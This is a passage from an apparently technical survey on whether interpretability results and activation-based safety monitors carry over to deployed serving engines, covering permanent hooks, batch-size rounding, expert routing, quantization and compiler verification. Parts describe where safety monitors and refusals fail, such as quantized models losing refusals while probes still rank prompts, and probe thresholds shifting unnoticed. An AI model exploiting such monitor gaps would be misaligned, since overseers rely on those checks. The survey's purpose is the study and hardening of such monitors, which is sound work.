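Measuring the deployed program directly seems to lead to a dilemma:

1. To read an internal value, the researcher has to add code to the deployed program.
2. The added code can change which kernels the compiler builds, and so the numbers they compute.
3. If the researcher removes the code afterwards, users get a program that no one measured.

The conclusion follows only if someone removes the hook. If the company that runs the model keeps the hook for every request, the program with the hook is the deployed program, and any changes the compiler makes because of the hook are part of what users get.

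This used to be too slow for most services, but *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) shows that it can be done with little slowdown. Its system, LMSM, uses probes and other detectors to stop harmful answers in vLLM. vLLM kept at least 96.4 percent of its normal throughput when LMSM's capture operation was inside the compiled model, but only 35 to 49 percent with a Python hook, which required eager execution.

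LMSM also checks that the hook runs. It adds its settings to the key that vLLM uses to find saved programs, so vLLM won't load one compiled without the hook. Each time the capture runs, it writes the current step number next to the activations, so an old number means the capture didn't run. When the developers deliberately removed the capture from 384 requests, LMSM detected every case and sent a fixed refusal instead of the model's answer.

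Permanent hooks cover only the places someone chose in advance. Researchers usually search through many activations to find an interesting one, and each new set of hooks can produce a new program. They can still search in whatever program is convenient, then add a permanent hook where they found the activation and repeat the decisive measurement there.

A permanent hook that only reads also can't show what an activation causes. To test this, the company could build in an edit that normally does nothing, such as multiplying m by a row of ones kept at a fixed place in memory. Multiplying by 1 is exact, so the edit adds no error. To run the experiment, the researcher sets one entry in the row to zero. The baseline, the experiment and users' requests can then all use the same kernels.

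OrigaMI already comes close to this. It can switch an app off within microseconds by disabling only the app's own kernels in the recorded CUDA graph. If the app had prevented a fusion, the kernels stay unfused after it is switched off. Blum and colleagues list this as a performance limitation, but it makes experiments cleaner because turning the app's edit on or off doesn't change the surrounding kernels.

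Whoever runs the engine has to keep maintaining the hooks. DMI-Lib's developers tested vLLM 0.17, LMSM supports 0.19, and Undercurrent accepts only 0.28. LMSM can't yet handle a model split across several GPUs, as the largest models are. Outside researchers can't add hooks to a company's private engine, so they depend on the company to run the measurement or give them access.

Permanent hooks also do not validate earlier findings from Transformers. A probe trained there may still have the wrong threshold for the activations vLLM computes. The simplest remedy is to retrain the probe on activations the permanent hook collects and test it on new requests to the same engine.

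## Rounding and batch size: the same weights, different numbers

Even with a permanent hook, a researcher can record two different values of m for the same prompt in the same serving engine. This can happen when the number of other requests on the GPU changes, even if the weights and code stay the same.

### Why other requests change a sum

The order in which a GPU kernel adds numbers depends on how it divides the work between the GPU's cores, and that often depends on the shape of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that variation in the order threads finish is not the main reason the same weights give different numbers. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, even though thousands of threads run at once.

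In the running example, each entry of Dm is a sum of 14,336 products. When the batch holds hundreds of tokens, there are enough entries to occupy every core, so the kernel can assign each sum to one core. With a single token, this would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum, for instance into four parts of 3,584 products, and add the four partial sums at the end.

Splitting a sum changes the order in which the kernel adds the numbers. In the earlier bfloat16 example, that order determined whether the result was 256 or 258. Real kernels usually keep running totals in 32 bits, so they lose much less precision. But by default, PyTorch allows some GPUs to round partial sums to bfloat16. Setting `allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` to `(False, False)` turns off both this rounding and the splitting.

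Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all involve long sums, so batch size can affect their results. SiLU works on one number at a time, so batch size normally doesn't affect it. Attention is the hardest case because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and during decoding there is often too little work to fill the GPU unless the kernel splits that sum. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a kernel might split the sum into four parts of 250 when the GPU has little other work and two parts of 500 when it has more.

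These differences can change the text a model generates. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if it computes the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to achieve this is to use one configuration for every batch size. For attention, Thinking Machines Lab splits the tokens into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts. If that size is 256, the 1,000 tokens always divide into three full parts and one of 232. All 1,000 answers were identical with these kernels.

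*CoRun* relies on a weaker property, position invariance, which only requires a request's result to stay the same when the request moves to another row or its neighbors change in a batch of the same size. Many fast kernels already have this property, so an engine can keep using them if it always runs them with the same batch shape.

vLLM and SGLang both now offer batch-invariant modes, but these are slow. In the first test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM took 42 seconds with the improved version of the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. The gap is wider on larger deployments. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen on four GPUs.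 SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as standard SGLang, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long as standard vLLM. The highest ratios come from loads at which the slower mode couldn't keep up and its queue kept growing.

Newer methods add much less latency. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that results change because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, holds constant the few numbers that determine which kernel the engine chooses. When tuned for the load, it takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard engine. *BlockLock* (2026) instead holds the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5 to 7 percent to vLLM's latency. But *LLM-42* (January 2026) described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification, so a researcher shouldn't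 assume that a public service uses it.

Batch invariance also doesn't cover everything an engine varies. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of next-token scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, the same mode with FlashAttention 3 matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. It matched in none of 90 comparisons when the engine processed the prompt in pieces of different sizes, and in only 5 of 384 between a token generated during decoding and the same token processed as part of a prompt. So a monitor that reruns a finished answer can get different numbers even in this mode.

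With full determinism, a researcher would still have to compare the traced graph with the deployed program, but there would be only one program to check instead of a different one for each level of server load.

### 768 probes under different batch sizes and precisions

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested how much these differences matter for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model ran with batches of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, bfloat16 and float16. Like bfloat16, float16 uses 16 bits, but it keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of eight and has a much smaller range.

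Khatri recorded the residual stream at four depths, at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Some probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified text messages as spam or ordinary. The probes were linear or had one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each one at batch size 4 in one format and tested it in the others. Gemma's activations were too large for float16 and became invalid, so Khatri dropped that combination, which left 768 probes.

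In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved Llama's activations at the end of the prompt by a median of 1.3 percent of their length. The same change in float16 moved them about an eighth as much, as expected from its three more bits of precision. In float32, Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations almost always stayed identical to the last bit. The differences grew only slightly with depth. Gemma was the only model for which every run used the same type of GPU, and changing its batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did. A researcher who matches the deployed program's precision but not its batch size may therefore remove less than half of the difference between their activations and the deployed model's.

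The probes were affected much less than the activations. To count changed verdicts, Khatri ran the same probe on the same example from two runs. This table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed:

| Difference between the two runs | End of prompt | Token 20, all | Token 20, same text | Token 20, different text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No such cases |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.018 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 15.8 |
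| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.143 | 3.63 | 0.28 | 13.2 |
| float32 or bfloat16 | 0.117 | 4.37 | 0.24 | 12.9 |
| All comparisons pooled | 0.076 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.9 |

"Same text" means that the two runs had chosen the same token at every position Khatri checked. The pooled row also includes comparisons of float16 with the other two formats. The bfloat16 row is a better guide to ordinary serving because the pooled row includes the float32 runs, which had no changes in 201,960 evaluations.

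Most of the changes in probe verdicts at token 20 happened because the model had generated different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size had changed the text in 25 percent of the examples by then. A different verdict on different text isn't necessarily a mistake, and Khatri found that the probes were about as accurate on the examples whose text had diverged. The rates of change on identical text, which never exceed 0.3 percent, are the relevant figures for whether a probe's reading carries over to another program.

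A company that wants to know why its monitor blocked an answer should save the tokens and run them through the model rather than generate the answer again. Generating it again might produce a different answer, and the monitor's result for that answer wouldn't explain why it blocked the first one.

### Why accuracy hid the changes

At token 20, 2.76 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average. Accuracy can stay nearly the same when many verdicts change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. Suppose a probe classifies 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. If 14 of its correct verdicts become wrong in a second run and 13 of its wrong ones become right, 27 messages get a different verdict, but accuracy falls only from 90 to 89.9 percent.

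In Khatri's data the changes nearly cancelled in this way, with 6,671 verdicts moving from the first class to the second and 6,813 moving the other way. Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model's answers. They ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load. Changing the load changed the text of the response on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

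Accuracy is the right measure for the claim that the residual stream contains information about spam, and that information clearly survives. If a frozen monitor blocks individual requests, the changed verdicts matter too, because whether some users' requests are blocked depends on how busy the engine is.

Khatri's study has several limits, and most of them probably make its numbers optimistic for a real safety monitor:

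- Batches of 4 to 16 are small. A production engine may process hundreds of requests together, with other kernels.
- Spam and film reviews are easy to classify. Safety monitors face harder cases, where more scores lie near the threshold.
- All runs used one software stack. The study doesn't compare eager with compiled code, or one serving engine with another, so it says nothing about fusion.
- For Llama and Qwen, the float32 runs used a different type of GPU from the 16-bit runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the type and number of GPUs can themselves change a model's answers. The batch-size comparisons don't have this problem.
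- Each probe was trained only once, so we can't compare these changes with the effect of retraining a probe from a different random start.

### When a verdict cannot change

A short calculation explains why the probes were so stable. A linear probe with weights w and offset b gives an activation a the score

s = w·a + b,

and its verdict depends on whether s is positive. If another program computes a + d instead of a, the score becomes s + w·d. The size of w·d is at most the length of w times the length of d, written ‖w‖ × ‖d‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So the verdict cannot change if

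‖w‖ × ‖d‖ < |s|.

This is the same idea as the earlier bound for the probe on m, but uses the overall length of the difference, which Khatri measured, instead of the largest difference in any one entry.

Suppose a has length 100 and w has length 0.5. In bfloat16, a difference of 1.3 percent gives d a length of 1.3, so the score can move by at most 0.65. A prompt with a score of 2 therefore keeps its verdict, but one with a score of 0.4 might not. In float16, d is about an eighth as long and the score can move by only about 0.08, so both prompts keep their verdicts. The 1.3 percent is a median, so a guarantee for every prompt would have to use the largest difference instead.

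In practice scores move far less than the bound allows, because the bound covers the worst case, in which d points in exactly the same direction as w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random d would typically move the score by 0.65 divided by the square root of 4,096, or about 0.01. If a tenth of all prompts have scores spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, only 0.2 percent of prompts lie within 0.01 of the threshold, and not all of those will cross it. This is close to the 0.14 percent that Khatri measured for bfloat16, although the numbers here are only illustrative. Real rounding differences also aren't random in direction. They tend to be largest in the directions in which the activations vary most, and a probe may well use those directions.

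The same inequality applies to the model's choice of the next token, with a different w, because the difference between two tokens' scores is also a weighted sum of the final activation. But there is much less room for error, because the top token has to outscore about 100,000 others and a sentence often has two nearly equally good continuations. Thinking Machines Lab collected 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In Khatri's data, a batch-size change in bfloat16 changed the first generated token in 2.1 percent of cases, 15 times the rate for probe verdicts at the same position.

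*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an extreme case of rounding error in Pythia-70M, a very small model that gives all tokens scores with a large common offset. The median score is 1,061, while the top two typically differ by 0.73. Between 1,024 and 2,048, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 8, so top scores of 1,061 and 1,060.27 would both round to 1,064 and tie. Running the model in bfloat16 raised its average prediction error from 4.55 to 6.68. With the same bfloat16 weights but float32 arithmetic, the error was 4.56, so nearly all of the increase came from doing the arithmetic in bfloat16.

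### Interventions: mostly indirect evidence

Probes only read values, so these results don't show whether findings from experiments that change values carry over. No published study appears to compare activation patching, steering or circuit scores on the same weights across batch sizes, between float32 and bfloat16, or across serving engines.

The definition of intervention equivalence gives a bound on how much the traced graph and the deployed program can disagree about an intervention's effect. Suppose they differ by at most ε in some output score, both in the unmodified run and after the intervention. The effect is the difference between those two runs, so the programs can disagree about it by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.1 and zeroing an entry of m lowers the refusal score by 1.5 in the traced graph, it lowers the score by between 1.3 and 1.7 in the deployed program. An effect of 0.05 in the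 traced graph could have the opposite sign in the deployed program. However, ε has not been measured after interventions, and a measurement on ordinary prompts may not apply because interventions can push the model into states those prompts never produce.

Small effects are the main worry, and the closest available measurement supports this. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied automated circuit discovery, which removes a model's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. On a standard GPT-2 task, the full-precision method scored 0.98 out of 1 at separating the known connections from the rest. Rounding all weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the score sharply, because many effects became smaller than the smallest step the format could represent or disappeared when added to larger numbers. Keeping just the component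 under test in 32 bits largely avoided the problem.

This test used a much coarser format than bfloat16 and also rounded the weights, so it doesn't measure ε for an ordinary 16-bit engine. But bfloat16 has the same problem on a finer scale. Its values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if an intervention changes an output score near 20 by 0.05, the stored scores will differ by either 0 or 0.125. A circuit with a threshold of 0.1 would include or exclude that connection more or less by chance. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) also examines steering at several precisions, but it quantizes the weights, which changes the model itself.

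Long answers add another problem, because an intervention and a rounding difference can each change the text that follows. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered a model inside vLLM and reported numerical instability over long reasoning traces. To compensate, the researchers ran each experiment on several versions of the same puzzle with different names. They also had to watch for a more serious fault in which vLLM discarded keys and values from its cache and later recomputed them without the steering, so part of an answer could lose the intervention.

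Rounding is much less of a concern for large effects. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, added a direction to Llama's residual stream and raised the rate of one behavior from 0 to 86 percent, while a random direction of the same length changed nothing. Rounding is very unlikely to produce or erase a difference that large. But suppose zeroing an entry of m reduces refusals from 480 of 500 prompts to 470. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, load alone changed 2.5 percent of final answers, which would be 12 or 13 prompts out of 500. Running the baseline several times at different batch sizes would show whether a drop of 10 is larger than the normal variation. Comparing the refusal score on the first generated token also helps, because at that point both runs have processed exactly the same text.

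### When rounding selects another path

In the cases so far, a small numerical difference changed a model's internal values only slightly until it changed a token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small difference can cause a large change within a single layer. These models replace the MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers has 128 experts and uses eight per token.

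A smaller router might keep only the two highest-scoring experts. If expert 2 scores 3.1, expert 7 scores 1.502 and expert 5 scores 1.501, the router picks 2 and 7, and softmax turns their scores into weights of about 0.83 and 0.17. If expert 2 outputs 1, expert 7 outputs 4 and expert 5 outputs −2 for one entry of the residual stream, the layer adds 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 4, or about 1.5, to that entry. But if rounding raises expert 5's score by 0.002, expert 5 replaces expert 7 and the layer adds only about 0.5. Higher precision would make such jumps rarer but wouldn't reduce their size.

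The best measurements come from research on reinforcement learning. Developers often generate a model's practice answers in a serving engine and calculate the updates in separate training software, so they have two programs running the same weights and a strong reason to compare them. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the serving engine SGLang, then ran the same text through the training software Megatron. About 10 percent of routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Differences spread at random over the 48 layers would have affected more than 99 percent of tokens, so the differences must be somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

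The effect on the output was smaller than these figures suggest, probably because the replaced expert usually has the lowest weight of the eight. The average KL divergence between the two programs' next-token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a similar model without experts. But tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the model with experts. Over many training steps, such gaps can make learning collapse.

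Routing can matter for interpretability even when it doesn't change the output. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two experts give the same result for a token, the model's output is the same whichever one the router picks. But if the deployed program sent the token to expert 5, a researcher who wants to read expert 7's inner activation will find nothing there, and setting expert 7's output to zero will have no effect.

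Ma and colleagues reduce the mismatch by recording which experts the serving engine picked and making the training software use the same ones. This halved the KL divergence, to nearly the level of the model without experts. *Relax* (2026) reports a 38 percent reduction for the same model, using a different measure. Interpretability researchers could use this method to make the traced graph follow the path that the user's request took, since SGLang can already return the chosen experts along with the text (*Miles v0.1*, 2026). Jin and colleagues object that replaying the choices biases training, because experts that the training software would have picked don't learn from those tokens. This bias doesn't affect researchers who only read activations.

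If the researcher sets an entry in layer 16 to zero, the routers in later layers may select different experts, and that may be part of how the entry affects the answer. Replaying the expert choices from the unmodified run would block that effect. The researcher would have to make the same intervention in the serving engine, record which experts the routers select there, and replay those choices.

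## Quantized deployment: when the function itself is changed

So far the traced graph and the deployed program have had the same weights. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, in fewer bits, usually eight or four. The deployed program then computes a different function, even if its kernels are correct.

### Rounding the weights

The simplest method gives each row of a weight matrix a scale s and replaces every weight w in the row with

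s × round(w / s).

Here s is the row's largest absolute weight divided by the largest integer the format allows, which is 7 in four bits and 127 in eight. Take a row with weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. In four bits, s is 0.1 and the weights become 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. In eight bits, the last weight becomes about 0.039 instead of 0. Widely used methods reduce the effect of this rounding. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original on sample text, and AWQ rescales the weights before rounding to protect the most important ones.

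*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) distinguishes methods by whether they round only the weights, both the weights and activations, or the stored keys and values. If an engine rounds only the weights, its kernels expand them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so m is still a 16-bit number but is computed from different weights. If the engine also rounds activations, m itself loses precision, often inside a fused kernel.

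Quantization is a hard case because it aims only to approximate the original function. A correct compiler preserves the behavior of the program it receives, but here that program already has rounded weights. If the rounding stopped the model from refusing, a correct compiler would preserve that failure. The compiler's guarantee covers only the step from the quantized graph to the kernels, so researchers have to measure or bound the change from the 16-bit model to the quantized graph separately. They could avoid this by tracing the quantized model, but they usually develop probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on 16-bit weights.

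### How far two estimates agree by sampling alone

One common test uses the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Researchers estimate it in both models and report the cosine of the angle between the two estimates, which is 1 if they point the same way. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) argues that this number means little unless we know how well two estimates from a single model would agree.

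To find out, split the n prompts in each class into two halves and estimate the direction from each half. Both estimates contain the true difference, of length δ, plus independent noise. If activations within a class vary with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the noise adds 4dσ²/n to the average squared length of an estimate. In the product of the two estimates the noise averages out, which leaves δ². The expected cosine is therefore

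E[cos] ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/k), with k = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ.

Varshney measured a ρ of 61.33 in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions. With 89 prompts per class, k is 217.9 and the expected cosine is 0.982. With 10 prompts per class, the expected cosine would be only 0.86.

Varshney then quantized the same model and compared its refusal direction with the 16-bit one. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, so the test detected no movement. At 4 bits it was 0.9647, an angle of about 15 degrees. Quantization might simply make the estimates noisier, so this cosine should be compared with the agreement between estimates within the 4-bit model. Over 200 random splits, the directions estimated from the two halves had a mean cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The 0.9647 is about three standard deviations below that mean, so the direction did rotate.

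The rule is conservative because the two models saw the same prompts and their sampling errors partly cancel. It also can't detect small rotations, so Varshney doesn't present the 8-bit result as proof that the direction stayed the same.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.996 for a quantized Llama 2. Varshney questioned this figure by the same reasoning, because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts behind it. But the paper's description of its method mentions 128 training prompts per class. If the cosine comes from those prompts, and Llama 2 separates the classes about as well as Qwen does, the formula gives a reference between 0.967 and 0.987, depending on how ρ grows with model size, and 0.996 is above that range. Sampling errors that the two estimates share can raise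 a cosine, but here they would make up less than 2 percent of each estimate's squared length. So 0.996 is fairly good evidence that the direction barely moved in that model.

### A shifted score and a weakened one

Even if a probe's direction is still right, its scores can change in two ways that need different repairs. Suppose a probe calls a prompt harmful if its score is above 0. For each class, the score is a signal of +2 or −2 plus an unrelated contribution of −1, 0 or 1. Quantization might add 4 to every score, or it might shrink the signal to +0.4 or −0.4 and leave the unrelated part alone:

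| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Correct at threshold 0 | Correct at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shifted | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Weakened | −0.6, 0.4, 1.4 | −1.4, −0.4, 0.6 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

AUROC, a standard measure for classifiers, is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It depends only on how the prompts rank, so adding 4 to every score doesn't change it. The shifted probe still has a perfect AUROC even though it now flags every harmless prompt.

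Varshney found the same pattern in artificial data. A large shift cut accuracy from 74 to 55 percent without changing AUROC, and resetting the threshold recovered 91 percent of the loss. After weakening, a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37 percent. A researcher can tell a shift from weakening by plotting each prompt's score in the quantized model against its score in the 16-bit model. A pure shift moves the line up or down but keeps its slope at 1, while weakening makes it flatter. The artificial data show that AUROC can miss a shift, but not how often real quantization causes one. Shifts are plausible because some methods store an offset along with each scale.

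### Studies that read activations

Probes seem to work almost as well after quantization. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, personal information and two other safety-relevant properties, then froze the probes and tested them on quantized versions of the models, in 840 combinations of probe, layer and method. The median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006 for each family of methods, and no probe fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning did far more damage, with 43 to 54 percent of the probes losing at least 0.05, compared with 1.9 percent after quantization. Fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model, a common way to customize a model cheaply, gave the worst results.

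This is good evidence that the information stays in the residual stream and that the old probe still ranks prompts correctly, but it doesn't show that the old threshold still works. Duan also recorded how many positives each probe catches at a low false-alarm rate, but the published figures combine quantization with fine-tuning.

Single features look much more fragile. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same sparse autoencoder to the 16-bit and quantized versions of Gemma 2 2B, then correlated each feature's activity in the 16-bit version with its activity in each quantized version on the same tokens. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. Of the active features, 99 percent survived at 8 bits, 51 percent at 6 bits, and 12 percent at 4 bits. Features with higher peak activity survived more often. At 6 bits, 92 percent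 of the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5 percent of the bottom quarter.

The two results are compatible because small errors largely cancel in a probe's score, as they did with bfloat16 rounding, but can mask a weak feature. The feature study also used the simplest rounding method, with one scale per row, which is cruder than GPTQ or AWQ.

The title of the feature study refers to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by about 6 percent, although 19 percent of features no longer passed the test. But the 16-bit model's perplexity was already 459 in the main setup and 46 in a second test. Both are very high for a model of this size, so the improvement may be an artifact of the setup. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform change in strength, so a feature that fires at half its old strength on every token still has a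 correlation of 1.

Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change in five models at 8 and 4 bits, but they mostly counted neurons. In the first layer of Phi-2, 21.5 percent of neurons were inactive at both 16 and 4 bits. A finding about one entry of m depends on whether the same neurons are inactive, which equal counts don't show. Their estimates of how many neurons contribute strongly to an answer changed more. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, the number fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits.

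### When the behavior changes but the direction doesn't

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the behavior of 51 combinations of six small models and several formats, looking for cases in which text quality held up but refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in seven of the 11 combinations that used the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ formats. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. Formats with five or more bits showed no such cases.

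Yet the refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the 16-bit model's. Without a reference from each model, we can't tell whether those directions moved. Even a cosine of 1 wouldn't rule out a loss of refusals, because cosine ignores length. If harmful prompts push the activations only half as far along the same direction, later layers may no longer produce a refusal. Kadadekar proposes testing the direction's length next.

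The lost refusals are consistent with the stable probes, because a probe can still detect that a request is harmful in a model that goes on to answer it. Qwen2.5 7B, the only model in both studies, is also not among the seven failures. The AWQ and GPTQ models ran in different software from the other formats, so some of the lost refusals could come from differences such as prompt formatting rather than from rounding.

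### Studies that intervene

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the running example. The researchers quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ and tested factual recall with prompts like "The capital of [country] is". Of the 7,777 facts that the 16-bit model recalled, the 4-bit model got 2,116 wrong. For those 2,116 facts, the researchers set the residual stream to zero at one layer and token at a time and recorded how much the correct answer's probability fell. The 4-bit model depended on the same layers and tokens as the 16-bit model, mainly the last token of the subject in early layers, but the effects were smaller. Copying the 16-bit model's activations into the 4-bit model at those locations largely restored the correct answer.

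At 2 bits, this structure was gone. Zeroing no longer identified particular places, and copying in a correct activation at the subject didn't help. The most active 1 percent of entries of m were mostly different from those in the 16-bit model. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100 to 42 percent on facts that the fully 4-bit model had recalled.

This suggests that a finding about where a computation happens is likely to hold in a 4-bit deployment, but the size of an effect needs to be measured again. The test zeroed a whole residual stream vector at a time, so it is weaker evidence about a single entry of m.

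Chhabra and Khalili intervened on the refusal direction in 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The best direction came from the same layer and token position as at 16 bits. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They re-estimated the direction inside each quantized model, so their results show that the mechanism still exists, but not that a steering vector from the 16-bit model still works.

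Varshney also ran that second test, with 45,000 completions, but withheld the rates because no one had checked the automatic refusal detector against human judgment. In an early run, the detector had counted 37.5 percent of answers to harmless prompts as refusals, mostly because the prompts asked for a summary of a missing passage and the model apologized. Varshney does report that removing the 16-bit direction suppressed most refusals at every precision tested. That fits the measured rotation, since removing a direction that is 15 degrees off still removes about 93 percent of the component along the correct one.

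Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used sparse autoencoders to intervene on models that they had pruned by removing half the weights, not on quantized models. In one test they changed a single fact about a city, such as its country, and checked whether other facts stayed the same. In the compressed model's residual stream, the original model's autoencoder did about as well as one trained on the compressed model. This may be relevant to quantization, because Duan found that rounding and mild pruning damage largely the same features. But the test compared two autoencoders on the same compressed model, so it doesn't show that a feature has the same effect before and after compression.

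### Simulated rounding and real kernels

The studies also differ in how they ran the quantized model. In a simulation, the researcher rounds the weights, converts them back to 16 bits and runs ordinary kernels.

| Study | What it measured | Reading or intervening | How the compressed model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney | Angle of the refusal direction | Reading, with steering rates withheld | Simulated, weights only |
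| Duan, on monitors | Ranking of prompts by frozen probes | Reading | Quantized checkpoints and libraries |
| Duan, on features | Activity of single features | Reading | Simulated, weights only |
| Singh and Sajjad | Counts of inactive and influential neurons | Reading | A quantization library, bitsandbytes |
| Kadadekar | Refusals and text quality | Mainly behavior | llama.cpp, AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ |
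| Zhou and colleagues | Effects of zeroing and copying activations | Intervening | GPTQ, weights only |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Effects of a re-estimated direction | Intervening | LLM.int8() and AWQ |
| Gupte and colleagues | Quality of sparse autoencoders | Both | Pruned, not quantized |

None of these studies reports reading or changing activations inside a serving engine such as vLLM. Kadadekar came closest to ordinary deployment by using llama.cpp, but measured only outputs. A simulation is a reasonable substitute for a real kernel when only the weights are quantized, because both expand the weights before multiplying. The remaining differences are the kind that fusion and batch size cause in any 16-bit model.

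If the engine rounds activations as well as weights, the simulation needs to round both, because an intervention can change how the activations are rounded. Suppose an 8-bit kernel picks a new scale for each token from the largest entry of m, and three of the entries are 12.7, 0.26 and 0.04. The scale is 12.7 / 127 = 0.1, so the kernel passes on 12.7, 0.3 and 0. If a researcher sets the first entry to zero before the conversion, and 0.26 is then the largest entry, the scale drops to about 0.002 and the kernel passes on 0, 0.26 and 0.041. The intervention was meant only to remove the first entry, but it also restored the third, which rounding had erased. In the 16-bit traced graph, the same intervention changes only the first entry.

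The researcher can separate the two effects by repeating the experiment with the scale fixed at its value from the unmodified run. If the model stops refusing only when the scale is allowed to change, the restored entries are part of the cause, along with the missing one.

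## What verified compilation and translation validation prove

Quantization changes the function before compilation begins. The compiler is then supposed to preserve the quantized function, and there are two established ways to prove that it did. A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every program it accepts. Translation validation checks each compilation separately by comparing the input program with the output program. Researchers developed both for ordinary software, to prove that compilation preserves a program's results. Neither generally requires the compiler to preserve the intermediate values.

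### CompCert's theorem

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which translates a large subset of the programming language C into machine code for safety-critical uses such as avionics. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines what it preserves in terms of observable behavior. A program's behavior consists of how it ends and a trace of its inputs and outputs. It can terminate, run forever or "go wrong", which means doing something undefined like reading past the end of an array. Write S ⇓ B if program S runs with behavior B. The theorem is then:

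If Comp(S) = C and S ⇓ B, and B is not a case of going wrong, then C ⇓ B.

Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step. The compiler and its proof total 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. In a small benchmark, the compiled code ran about 12 percent slower than code from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimization level.

The theorem's designers deliberately limited what it guarantees. It allows CompCert to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified. If the source program can go wrong, the theorem does not cover that run. For example, a source program goes wrong if it divides by zero, even if it never uses the result. The compiler may delete the unused division, and the compiled program then runs normally.

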